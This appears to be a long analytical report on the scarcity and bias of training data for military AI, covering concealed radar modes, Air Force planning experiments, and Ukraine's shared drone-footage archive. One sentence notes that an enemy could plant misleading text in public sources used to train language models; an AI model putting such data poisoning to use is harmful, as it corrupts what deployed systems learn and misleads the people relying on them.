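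False alarms would make a rare mode harder to find. For most of the known types, between 1% and 4% of signals also came out as unidentified. If an aircraft receives 10,000 familiar signals and 2% fall outside the boundaries, the result is 200 false unknowns. Ten transmissions in a real reserve mode could easily go unnoticed among them.

Even with a perfect detector of new signals, the crew would have to decide what each signal came from, which could be a missile battery, an ally's new radio or a fishing boat. Casterline and colleagues expect that identifying a specific transmitter with confidence will also require its direction, location and other clues. Someone also has to work out how to jam it.

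### Parnas's objection

The computer scientist David Parnas raised a more general version of this problem in 1985, the year he resigned from the computing panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that nobody can write software to aim such weapons without making assumptions about the characteristics of enemy weapons and targets. Programmers use these assumptions to decide how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. If the enemy can change some of these characteristics "on the day of battle", the software will probably contain "subtle but fatal errors". The system would also have to tell warheads from decoys, whose characteristics would be unknown too.

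Parnas also pointed out that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and that the war would last between 30 and 90 minutes, which leaves no time to fix anything.

Parnas was discussing handwritten programs, but training a model on examples doesn't remove the difficulty. A programmer who assumes that warheads tumble in a certain way has to write the assumption down, and a colleague can question it. If every warhead in a training set tumbles that way, the model may come to depend on that motion without anyone noticing the assumption.

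The objection is much weaker for long wars. In Parnas's own account, military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam the trucks carrying computers had debugging notes on their walls. The F-35 update in 2022 was a repair of this kind. It doesn't contradict Parnas, who argued that a missile defence would offer no chance for such repairs. The objection still seems largely right for a weapon that has to work in the first hour of a war, and Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) revives it for today's military AI.

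### When hiding pays

Hiding a mode also has a cost, because a mode that stays switched off is no use in peacetime. Suppose a mode is worth 100 in a war if the enemy doesn't know about it and 30 if the enemy does. One open use in peacetime, perhaps to track aircraft on the other side of a border, is worth 5. Each use carries a 20% chance that the enemy intercepts the signal. If war is certain, the expected loss from one use is

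$$0.2\times(100-30)=14$$

This is more than 5, so the army hides the mode. If the chance of war is 30%, the expected loss is 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, and the army uses the mode openly. The two options are equal when the chance of war is 5/14, or about 36%.

An army is relatively open when it doesn't expect to fight, and it becomes more secretive as war approaches. An archive collected over twenty calm years may therefore describe the army as it was when it didn't expect to fight.

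The example also shows that the argument's conclusion needs correcting, because the decision to withhold a mode depends on how much of its value comes from secrecy. If a mode is worth 100 when unknown and 90 when known, the army loses only 2 by using it openly once, even if war is certain, so it uses it. Some very valuable equipment may therefore be well represented in the data. The missing examples are the ones whose value would fall sharply if the enemy had them, a narrower group than everything of military importance.

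The calculation covers a single use, but frequent use changes the answer because an army can lose a secret only once. Fourteen open uses are worth 70 in total and have a 96% chance of revealing the mode. The expected loss is therefore about 67, so open use is the better choice even if war is certain. This suggests that an army will reserve a mode for war only if it has an ordinary one that does the peacetime work almost as well. Everybody's library will then contain mostly data on the ordinary mode.

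Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a similar choice mathematically: using a secret flaw in an enemy's computers today may prevent its use later. The University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* defines the model's two central properties. Stealth is the chance that a resource stays undiscovered if used, and persistence is the chance that it stays undiscovered if unused. The radar mode above has a stealth of 80% and, unrealistically, a persistence of 100%. Suppose instead that a spy has a 70% chance of revealing the mode before the war. The loss from one open use is then only 30% of 14, or 4.2, so the army may as well use it.

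Crews also need practice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon system is likely to disappoint in action if its secrecy prevents anyone from practising with it in realistic conditions. In the example, the value of using the mode once in the open, if war is certain, is

$$5+0.8\times100+0.2\times30=91$$

The hidden mode is worth 100 only if its crew can operate it perfectly. If lack of practice lowers that value by more than 9, and one open session would prevent this, the army should practise in the open. Simulators reduce this loss. According to Defense News, F-35 pilots want more of them, partly to rehearse moves they don't want to show in the open.

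### What enemies show anyway

States also reveal weapons on purpose, because a secret weapon can't deter or impress anyone. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* gives the American B-1 and B-2 bombers and the F-117 stealth aircraft as examples. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the purpose is to make rivals doubt their own weapons and waste money on poor responses.

Deliberate displays give a rival examples to collect, but the sample is biased. According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. If so, the capabilities that stay hidden are mostly those that a state couldn't replace and a rival could counter. The worked example is consistent with this, since a capability that is easy to counter loses the most value when an enemy learns of it.

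A state can also show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In Holmes's example, a navy might disclose enough about an anti-ship missile to convince others that it can hit ships several hundred miles away, but keep the technical data secret. The value of such a display to a rival's engineers depends on the sensor. They can photograph a missile launcher's shape at a parade, but only in daylight and on tarmac. They learn nothing about its radio signals or where its crew will hide it in a war.

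Exports, exercises and captured equipment reveal more. A rival may be able to examine a radar that a third country has bought, although the seller can leave the reserve modes out of the export version. Exercises show how units behave as well as what they own, but commanders who expect satellites overhead can have them act differently. A captured radar is probably the best source because engineers can take it apart and look for modes that its crew never used, but most captures happen after the war has begun.

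Large objects, such as the Chinese destroyers in the American image collection, are the hardest for an enemy to hide. Mobile launchers are easier to hide, and nets or decoys can spoil the pictures that satellites do get. A reserve mode is the easiest to hide because nobody can record it until someone transmits in it. The incentive argument is therefore strong for signals and tactics, weaker for vehicles and weakest for ships and airfields.

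War forces armies to reveal many of the modes they held in reserve, because a mode is useless if nobody switches it on. The data shortage should therefore be worst on the first day and ease as each side records the other, although both sides also keep changing their methods, as they have in Ukraine. An army can try to save its best modes for a larger war. Suppose Russia had a mode it wanted to keep secret from NATO, and using it against Ukraine was worth 40 units. With F-35s collecting signals across the border, the chance of interception might be 50%. If interception would reduce the mode's value in a war with NATO by 70 units, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 70 = 35 even if that war were certain, so Russia would still do better to switch the mode on.

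## Why military decisions are harder to learn than targets

Anyone with access to a tank can check whether a picture of it is labelled correctly, but a plan to capture a bridge has no correct label. The attack may succeed because the plan was good, because the defenders had run out of ammunition, or because it rained. A decision-support system that proposes plans has to learn from such outcomes, which are even scarcer than good pictures.

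### One outcome for each plan

Write $Y(a)$ for the result if a commander chooses plan $a$, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The benefit of choosing plan $a$ over plan $b$ is

$$Y(a)-Y(b)$$

A commander carries out only one plan, so nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have turned out. This is a worse problem than missing labels after an air strike, because the rejected plan never produced a result, while the object a missile destroyed was either a launcher or a truck even if nobody finds out which.

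Medical researchers face the same difficulty, and they address it by giving each treatment to many similar patients. There aren't enough similar battles to test military plans this way. If one plan works 60% of the time and another works 50%, researchers would have to try each plan nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

Medical researchers also assign treatments at random, whereas commanders choose plans to suit the situation. Suppose they mostly use a bold plan against weak enemies and a cautious plan against strong ones:

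| Plan | Wins against weak enemies | Wins against strong enemies | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Cautious | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

A model trained only on the totals learns that the bold plan is better, although the cautious plan did better against both kinds of enemy. Recording each enemy's strength would solve this, but commanders often have only a rough guess at the time, and that guess may never be entered in a database.

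### What cheap prediction makes valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, the things people need alongside it become more valuable. Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, compares this to cheaper bread increasing the demand for butter and jam. Prediction needs good data and clear judgment, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that war may provide less of both than business does.

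Prediction here means filling in missing information, which includes naming the object in an image. Judgment means deciding how much each possible result matters. In Lindsay's example, a forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a building is a headquarters and a 20% chance that it is a school. If a commander thinks hitting a school is nine times as bad as hitting a headquarters is good, a strike makes sense only when the chance of a headquarters is above 90%. For a commander who thinks it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Both accept the model's prediction, but only the second would strike. A more accurate model wouldn't settle their disagreement about how to weigh the two outcomes.

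Faster prediction also creates more decisions. If analysts can assess ten buildings a day and a program can assess a thousand, someone has to decide what to do about a hundred times as many buildings.

As data and judgment become more valuable to one side, its adversary has more reason to attack them. The adversary can corrupt data with decoys or false records, and it can make judgment harder by putting a headquarters next to a school, so that the officers, lawyers and allied governments who must approve a strike disagree about the risk.

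A model could learn judgment from commanders' past decisions if they were the kind that officers make every day. Data on rare decisions are too scarce for this, and the model would also copy the commanders' mistakes.

### Lindsay's eight conditions

Lindsay takes a list of eight conditions from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Machine learning is most suitable when:

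1. The inputs and outputs are well defined.
2. Large digital datasets pair inputs with outputs, or somebody can create them.
3. The task gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures.
4. The task doesn't need long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. People can tolerate errors.
7. The thing the model is learning doesn't change quickly.
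8. The task needs no special physical skill.

Lindsay finds that war complicates all eight conditions, though the sixth seems easier to meet because most commanders accept some error. The fourth has mattered less since 2023 because newer models are much better at long chains of reasoning. The eighth hardly matters for software that only proposes plans. The conditions on data, feedback and stability still matter because wars are infrequent and differ from one another, however good the model is.

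Lindsay cites the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, who wrote that every war is full of unique episodes. Ranges and exercises can supply training data for some tactical situations, but Lindsay expects real combat to bring many surprises. The problem is more serious for larger decisions because they provide fewer examples. A year of fighting might include 100,000 artillery missions, a few dozen large offensives and one decision to negotiate.

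Feedback on military decisions is poor because the goals of a war are ambiguous and people disagree about them. Lindsay says that militaries fall back on measuring their own performance. For example, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran, and had cut targeting times from days to seconds (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A model trained to improve those figures would learn to strike more targets faster. The figures don't measure whether the strikes helped to achieve the war's aims, which historians may still be debating in twenty years.

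Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the faster change would undermine stability, which is one of the conditions AI needs. If a military takes four months to collect and label the results of its attacks, and the enemy changes tactics every three months, each new model is trained on tactics the enemy no longer uses. Faster retraining helps, but after every change the military has to start again with very few relevant examples.

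### Exercises, wargames, simulators and public text

Chess programs learn to handle opponents who adapt by playing millions of games against themselves under fixed rules. Militaries can produce practice games in several ways, but each leaves out part of a war.

Exercises involve real crews and equipment, so their records include real delays, breakdowns and misunderstandings. But nobody is trying to kill the participants, and the people playing the enemy often belong to the same military. The records can show how long a column takes to refuel, but not how a battalion behaves after it has lost a third of its vehicles.

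Wargames focus on decisions, but each one takes time and produces few examples. They also leave out much of the confusion of war. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even on the American side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI imitations of commanders and operators will help, and that the Air Force has asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent every entity.

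This would produce many more games, but an imitation of a Chinese commander needs data on Chinese commanders. David Deptula, a retired American general, pointed out at the same event that China hasn't recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. The imitation would have to rely on published doctrine, exercises and the guesses of American analysts. If it did something surprising, nobody would know whether a real Chinese commander would do the same.

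A simulator removes the problem of repetition, since it can run two plans 400 times each in an afternoon. It can also give the wrong answer every time. Suppose a plan needs at least two hits from three missiles, and the simulator assumes that each missile hits 70% of the time. The plan then succeeds in 78% of runs and beats an alternative that succeeds in 65%. If enemy jamming cuts the real hit rate to 50%, the missile plan works only half the time and the alternative is better. More runs would only make the wrong answer more precise. (This is Parnas's objection again, with the programmers' assumptions now inside the simulator.)

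The Pentagon is trying to make its simulations more realistic. Ender's Foundry, a project to develop new tactics in simulation, uses data from live exercises, according to Stanley. This data should improve the simulation of American forces more than the simulation of enemy forces.

Language models are trained on public text, including military manuals, memoirs and histories. This text contains a lot of general knowledge about war but leaves out most current plans and weapon data, which are secret. Histories also focus on famous battles and include little about the plans that commanders rejected. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's experiments with AI planners, warns that such models may not recognise military jargon and acronyms. An enemy could also plant misleading text in the public sources used for training.

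### The Air Force planning experiments

The Air Force began testing AI planning tools in 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It reported that in the first round, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than humans did.

In the second round, held in Las Vegas in July, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write tools that choose the best available weapon system for an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) explains why this is slow for humans. One target may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them, and the planner must also consider the weather and the risk to civilians. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, tried the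 tools in 45-minute simulations and told the programmers what to fix. The final demonstrations compared humans alone with humans using the tools.

Major General Robert Claude later told reporters that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not considering which sensor suited the weather.

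Ohlund's account is more favourable. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools were sixteen times faster, with error rates similar to those of humans. Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, also reports that they were about as accurate as humans. Claude and Ohlund may both be right about the errors, because human plans can be unworkable too. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. They probably measure different things, so neither is a reliable estimate of how much time a headquarters would save.

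Checking the plans also takes time. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an officer could check only the top few, but that saves time only if valid plans rank first.

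AI outperformed people more clearly in the third round, in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool scored 97% and was much faster, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports Ohlund's reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real weapon data. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. It is also unfair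 to compare the 97% score with the typical human, because it came from the best tool.

Producing plans is also one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, it would get the whole sequence right only about 67% of the time.

In the experiment, humans and AI tools both received about 20 pages of documents, including each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, which is among the hardest things to know in a war. The evaluators then judged whether a plan was workable, and no enemy tried to defeat it. The experiment is good evidence that AI can quickly turn clean data into workable options, but weak evidence about whether those options would win a battle.

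Later rounds have become more complicated. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to produce plans. A battle manager said that one task used to take up to an hour and that there was now time for five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund has since said that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", as Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score.

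### Training on classified data

Some of the missing data exist but are secret. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, claims in its AI strategy that no other military can replicate its data from two decades of operations. It orders every part of the department to list its data, and anyone who refuses a request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

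In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data centre that holds the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance for the rare cases in which they saw any of it. Officials wanted to test the models first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

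Models already read classified documents, but training on them would store some of their contents in every copy of the model. That would make the knowledge easier to use, but also easier to leak to someone without permission to see it. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes agreements that seven companies signed in May, which cover putting models on classified networks but not necessarily training them on what is there.

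Two weeks later, Stanley confirmed to Congress that the Pentagon plans national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each to train the largest models on classified datasets. Smaller regional centres would adjust models to local data, such as the equipment used in the Indo-Pacific.

Training on classified data should help models with jargon, and it would replace the approximate weapon data used in the DASH experiments with real figures. But models still won't learn what would have happened under the plans that commanders rejected. Much of the classified data, like Maven's first drone video, also comes from wars against insurgents, who had no air force or navy.

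### Where the records are good

AI looks most promising in routine military work. Lindsay accepts that it is finding uses in logistics, administration and intelligence, and argues that military information systems work well when organisations have settled procedures for stable problems. According to Stanley, the Pentagon's data team opened up two-way sharing of logistics and personnel records during the war with Iran.

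A model can learn to predict when an aircraft part will fail from maintenance records. An air force with 500 aircraft collects 182,500 aircraft-days of records a year. If a fuel pump fails once in every 1,000 aircraft-days, that gives about 180 failures to learn from, each confirmed by a mechanic. Air tasking, the daily job of assigning aircraft to missions, also leaves a record of what the planners ordered and what flew. A model can learn from these records how long missions take and how often they are cancelled, but not whether a mission was worth flying.

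Software can check some parts of a combat plan without a battle, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target and whether a weapon fits under its wing. Claude's example of the wrong sensor for the weather is an error that software can catch this way, so better software and data could remove many such errors.

War disrupts routine work too. Aircraft fly more often and from damaged bases, and enemies attack depots and computers. Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. A model trained on peacetime fuel pumps would probably make worse predictions then, but mechanics would notice within days or weeks. Every failed pump they replaced would also give the model another correctly labelled example.

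## Combat footage from Ukraine and how far it eases the shortage

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the claim that armies lack battlefield data. It has filmed almost five years of full-scale war, and in 2026 it began letting its allies train models on the footage. The recordings show Russian vehicles and soldiers in combat, day and night, in snow and in summer. They would have prevented much of Maven's trouble in early 2022. But they cover only one war against one enemy, and both sides keep changing how they fight.

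### What the archives hold

Most of the footage comes from drones and passes through DELTA, the software that Ukrainian commanders use to follow the battle. On live video, troops see green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces, and orange ones where it is hard to tell the two apart (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*).

Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training models of this kind, holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, according to the ministry's release of 10 August 2026, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. A frame is one still image from a video, and annotating it usually means drawing a box around each object and naming it. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones among the targets. The footage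 comes from daylight and infrared cameras. Developers can choose narrow categories, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which summarises a New York Times report of November 2026.

Footage from attack drones supplies the low, sideways views that military archives tend to lack. It can also resolve doubtful labels, but only for objects that somebody decided to attack. A reconnaissance drone may show only a dark shape under trees, which can be identified once an attack drone films it from a few metres away.

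A Ukrainian government technology programme set up a separate, narrower collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. It opened in January 2026 with recordings of Russian aerial threats, above all Shahed-type drones, so that companies could train interceptors to find and destroy them. At first only Ukrainian firms could use it because the data were sensitive, as Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. By June more than 100 Ukrainian firms had access, according to Hubina (2026) in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*.

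A third source is Enabled Intelligence, a private startup in Virginia. It added half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage to its data library in June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). The number of hours is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from the footage, because somebody has to label it. Labelling one frame from each minute of video, at a minute per frame, would take one full-time analyst about 250 years.

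News reports often mix up these quantities. Glavnoe.in.ua reports five million videos, but the ministry counts five million frames, which would make only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, credits the ministry's portal with more than two million hours. That figure probably belongs to the archive of OCHI, a non-profit's system that began by showing commanders the video from nearby drone crews on one screen. The Express Tribune's *Ukraine collects 2 million hours of drone footage to train AI* (2024) had given the same figure for OCHI eighteen months earlier.

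### How much variety 5 million frames contain

Because frames from one flight look much alike, 5 million of them are worth far fewer than 5 million separate pictures. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If $n$ frames come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the frames in a group are, from 0 to 1, the collection is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. In March the ministry spoke of "tens of thousands" of combat flights. With 50,000 flights, 100 frames from each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 5 million frames are worth about 99,000. This is still a very good collection, and it samples real combat far better than the Middle Eastern footage that Maven started with.

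### What the 70% figure leaves out

The ministry also reports that a detection system trained on this dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The number of streams measures the system's workload. The 70% looks like a measure of accuracy, but the ministry doesn't explain in its release how the figure was calculated.

The 70% figure may leave out targets that nobody noticed, as strike records do. Suppose 100 vehicles are in view of the drones, and 40 are hidden so well that even the people reviewing the video miss them. If the system finds 42 of the other 60, it scores 70% but has found only 42% of all the vehicles.

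The score also depends on whether the ministry counted frames or objects. A weak detector that recognises a truck in only 10% of frames has a 72% chance of catching it at least once in twelve frames, if its errors are independent. (They usually aren't, because a branch that hides the truck in one frame tends to hide it in the next.)

The release gives no false-alarm rate either. The head of a company that has used the platform told The New York Times that false alarms were below 5% during training. This could mean that fewer than 5% of alarms were false, which would be excellent, or that fewer than 5% of empty frames set off an alarm. If 5% of empty frames did, a drone checking one frame a second over empty fields would raise 180 false alarms an hour.

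Training frames may also make the task look easier than it is. The database contains more than 6 million recorded objects, according to Channel 24's *Британські автономні рої дронів готують до війни за допомогою бази даних*. That is more than one per frame on average, whereas a drone on patrol mostly films empty ground.

There is better evidence that the data are useful. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found in early 2025 that drones with AI trained on battlefield data often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense reported her finding in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. In one common arrangement, though, the operator picks the target and the software only steers the drone through the last part of the flight, which is much easier than finding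 the target.

### From Ukrainian firms to British and Danish ones

Kyiv opened Avengers Labs to foreigners in stages. On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allies would be able to train models on Ukrainian data. In April Ukraine promised German partners access to data from DELTA (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). By August the first Ukrainian companies had signed licences. Applicants must not be under sanctions or have Russian owners, managers or businesses.

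President Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August that made Britain the first foreign partner. The agreement, set out in the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, creates no legal obligations, leaves each country in control of its own data, and starts with pilot projects.

On 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to twelve companies to propose uses for Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, especially models that keep a drone working when it loses satellite navigation or contact with its operator. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, notes that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before. The invitation added access to the system on which Ukrainian firms train their models. Companies that win a place must still pass Ukrainian export controls,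 according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). By then, more than 30 Ukrainian firms were training models on the platform, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front. Denmark joined on 18 November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

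### Training on data that stay put

Partners use the archive without receiving a copy. The platform runs on an encrypted cloud service outside Ukraine. A company chooses a category, and its model trains on thousands or tens of thousands of matching images inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system. Developers judge the model by how many targets it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Only the model's trained parameters leave the sandbox, and developers can then load the finished model onto the computer of a drone, a ground robot or a boat.

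Ukraine also removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

The arrangement protects Ukraine, but it makes a model's errors harder to diagnose. When a model keeps missing trucks, engineers normally look at the pictures it got wrong. They might find a new kind of netting, motion blur or a batch of bad labels. A British company that can't view the footage would have to ask the ministry's staff or guess.

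### Would the models work in another war?

Bondar warns, according to Glavnoe.in.ua, that a system trained on Russian equipment in the Ukrainian countryside may be worse at finding Iranian missile launchers in a desert. This is an expert's judgement, and neither the ministry's August release nor the British government's announcement gives a score for a model tested outside Ukraine. The closest measured comparison is Maven's weaker performance in the Philippines, which suggests that she is right to worry.

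The footage's usefulness depends largely on who is using the model. Denmark and Britain worry mainly about Russia, so they would face largely the same vehicles as Ukraine does, and a Baltic forest in winter looks something like a Ukrainian one. For these countries the archive may be close to representative. An army preparing for a war over Taiwan would gain much less, because it needs pictures of Chinese ships and landing craft at sea. It might still save some effort by retraining a model that already recognises vehicles on a smaller set of local images.

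The archive's sensors also limit its use. Frames from daylight and infrared cameras are of little use for training a missile that finds its target by radar, and they contain no data on the radar modes Russia is holding back for a larger war.

Britain is about to test a system that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders. The first site is a British base, where the system is meant to guard against "protestors" and spies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The project presumably relies on Ukrainian recordings other than drone video, which can't teach a model how footsteps affect a buried cable. Protesters at a fence in England are also very different from Russian infantry, so the false-alarm rate, if the government published it, would be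 a useful early measurement of how well Ukrainian data work elsewhere.

A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain is considering using the data for decision support as well (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The frames could help decision-support software identify targets, but not choose between plans.

### How fast the frames go out of date

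C-UAS Hub, a site about defence against drones, reports that drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks. Vehicles change more slowly, but crews add armour and camouflage, and soldiers learn new ways to avoid being seen. The ministry's August release includes no figure for how much these changes reduce a model's performance, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

If, every six weeks, 10% of the targets that still look as they did in the archive changed enough to make their old frames misleading, about 40% of the frames would still be good after a year. If Ukraine collected its 5 million frames evenly over four years, about 27% of them, or 1.3 million, would match what a drone would see today.

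That estimate is probably too pessimistic for tanks, since an old frame of a tank still shows its hull, tracks and the snow around it. It may be too optimistic for drones. Camouflage is the hardest case because it is easy to change and is designed to defeat recognition. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggested that Lancets could hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but didn't show them going after camouflaged targets.

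Because Ukraine is still fighting, the ministry keeps adding new frames that can replace outdated ones, but its partners get them later. If the delay were three months, a foreign company's newest pictures of Russian drones would be two design changes behind. The supply of new combat frames will stop for everyone once the war ends.

Ukraine could easily measure how much less useful its footage becomes with age by training one model on frames from before 2025 and another on an equal number of recent frames, then comparing their scores on footage from the past month. Training on one part of the front and testing on another would be a similar, though milder, test of whether the data transfers to other places.

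### What Ukraine gets in return

Access is free, but companies must give the Ukrainian armed forces licences for any software they develop with the data. Ukraine also hopes to keep its allies' interest and funding in a long war, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The archive gives Ukraine bargaining power, and keeping it in a sandbox adds to that power because a country that had downloaded everything would have less reason to stay on good terms. Ukraine also benefits as the footage ages, since partners have to come back for new frames.

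Britain may have given more than software in exchange for access. It agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about British components of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine can set up assembly lines. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, treats this as part of the exchange. The British government mentions both decisions in one announcement but doesn't say that either was made in return for the other.

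These incentives are a reason to read the official figures with some care, because an archive that sounds larger and more accurate is worth more. Some of the people involved also have money at stake. Since leaving office, Fedorov has founded a fund that aims to field a fully autonomous AI weapon in 2027, and one of its main investors is Alex Karp, the head of Palantir.

Russia is also collecting combat data. It is not publicly known whether Russia shares the data with Iran, China or North Korea, which might want to know how Western equipment looks in battle.

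### The people in the footage

Many of the recordings show people who are about to die. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Such scenes are useful for training because people under attack move in ways that parades and exercises wouldn't show. The people filmed never agreed to help improve the weapon, and removing names and locations to protect Ukrainian soldiers doesn't address that lack of consent.

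The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but the ministry's public list of targets includes infantry without mentioning these exceptions. If the archive labels a surrendering soldier as infantry, a model will learn to mark him as a target. A human who confirms each strike might catch the mistake, and most AI drones in use still need that confirmation. But both sides have used a few fully autonomous attack drones, and one of Russia's killed three people in a southern Ukrainian town in July.

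The licence for Avengers Labs has no clause on human rights, according to Glavnoe.in.ua. Ukrainian officials expect each partner's government to make sure its companies and armed forces follow the Geneva Conventions. Oleksandra Matviichuk, whose Center for Civil Liberties shared the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize, wants Ukraine to be especially careful about giving data to states that don't accept a duty to hand over suspected war criminals to the International Criminal Court. She named the United States as one of them.

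## Synthetic data and pretrained models as substitutes

Ukraine's archive is of little use to an army that expects a different enemy or finds its targets by radar. Such an army can try to manage with few or no real examples. Its engineers can simulate images from a 3D model of a vehicle, create them with a generative model, or start from a vision model already trained on billions of ordinary pictures. The first two methods produce synthetic data, meaning images that no sensor recorded. All three help with vehicles that somebody has already seen, but much less with a design that the enemy has kept hidden.

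### How a simulator makes a radar image

The simulator starts with a 3D model built from small flat facets. Engineers give each facet a material, put the vehicle on a patch of ground and choose the radar's position. One common kind of simulator then sends out imaginary rays. A ray travelling in direction $d$ that hits a facet with perpendicular $n$ leaves in the direction

$$r=d-2(d\cdot n)\,n$$

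Suppose a radar ray comes down at 45 degrees, so $d=(1,-1)$. It bounces off flat ground along $(1,1)$, then hits the vehicle's upright side and leaves along $(-1,1)$, straight back to the radar. This is why the line where a vehicle meets the ground often looks bright in a radar image. If the real vehicle's side leans by 5 degrees, the ray leaves 10 degrees off course and much of the echo misses the radar.

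Next, the simulator adds up all the echoes that fall in the same pixel:

$$\sum_k A_k\,e^{4\pi i R_k/\lambda}$$

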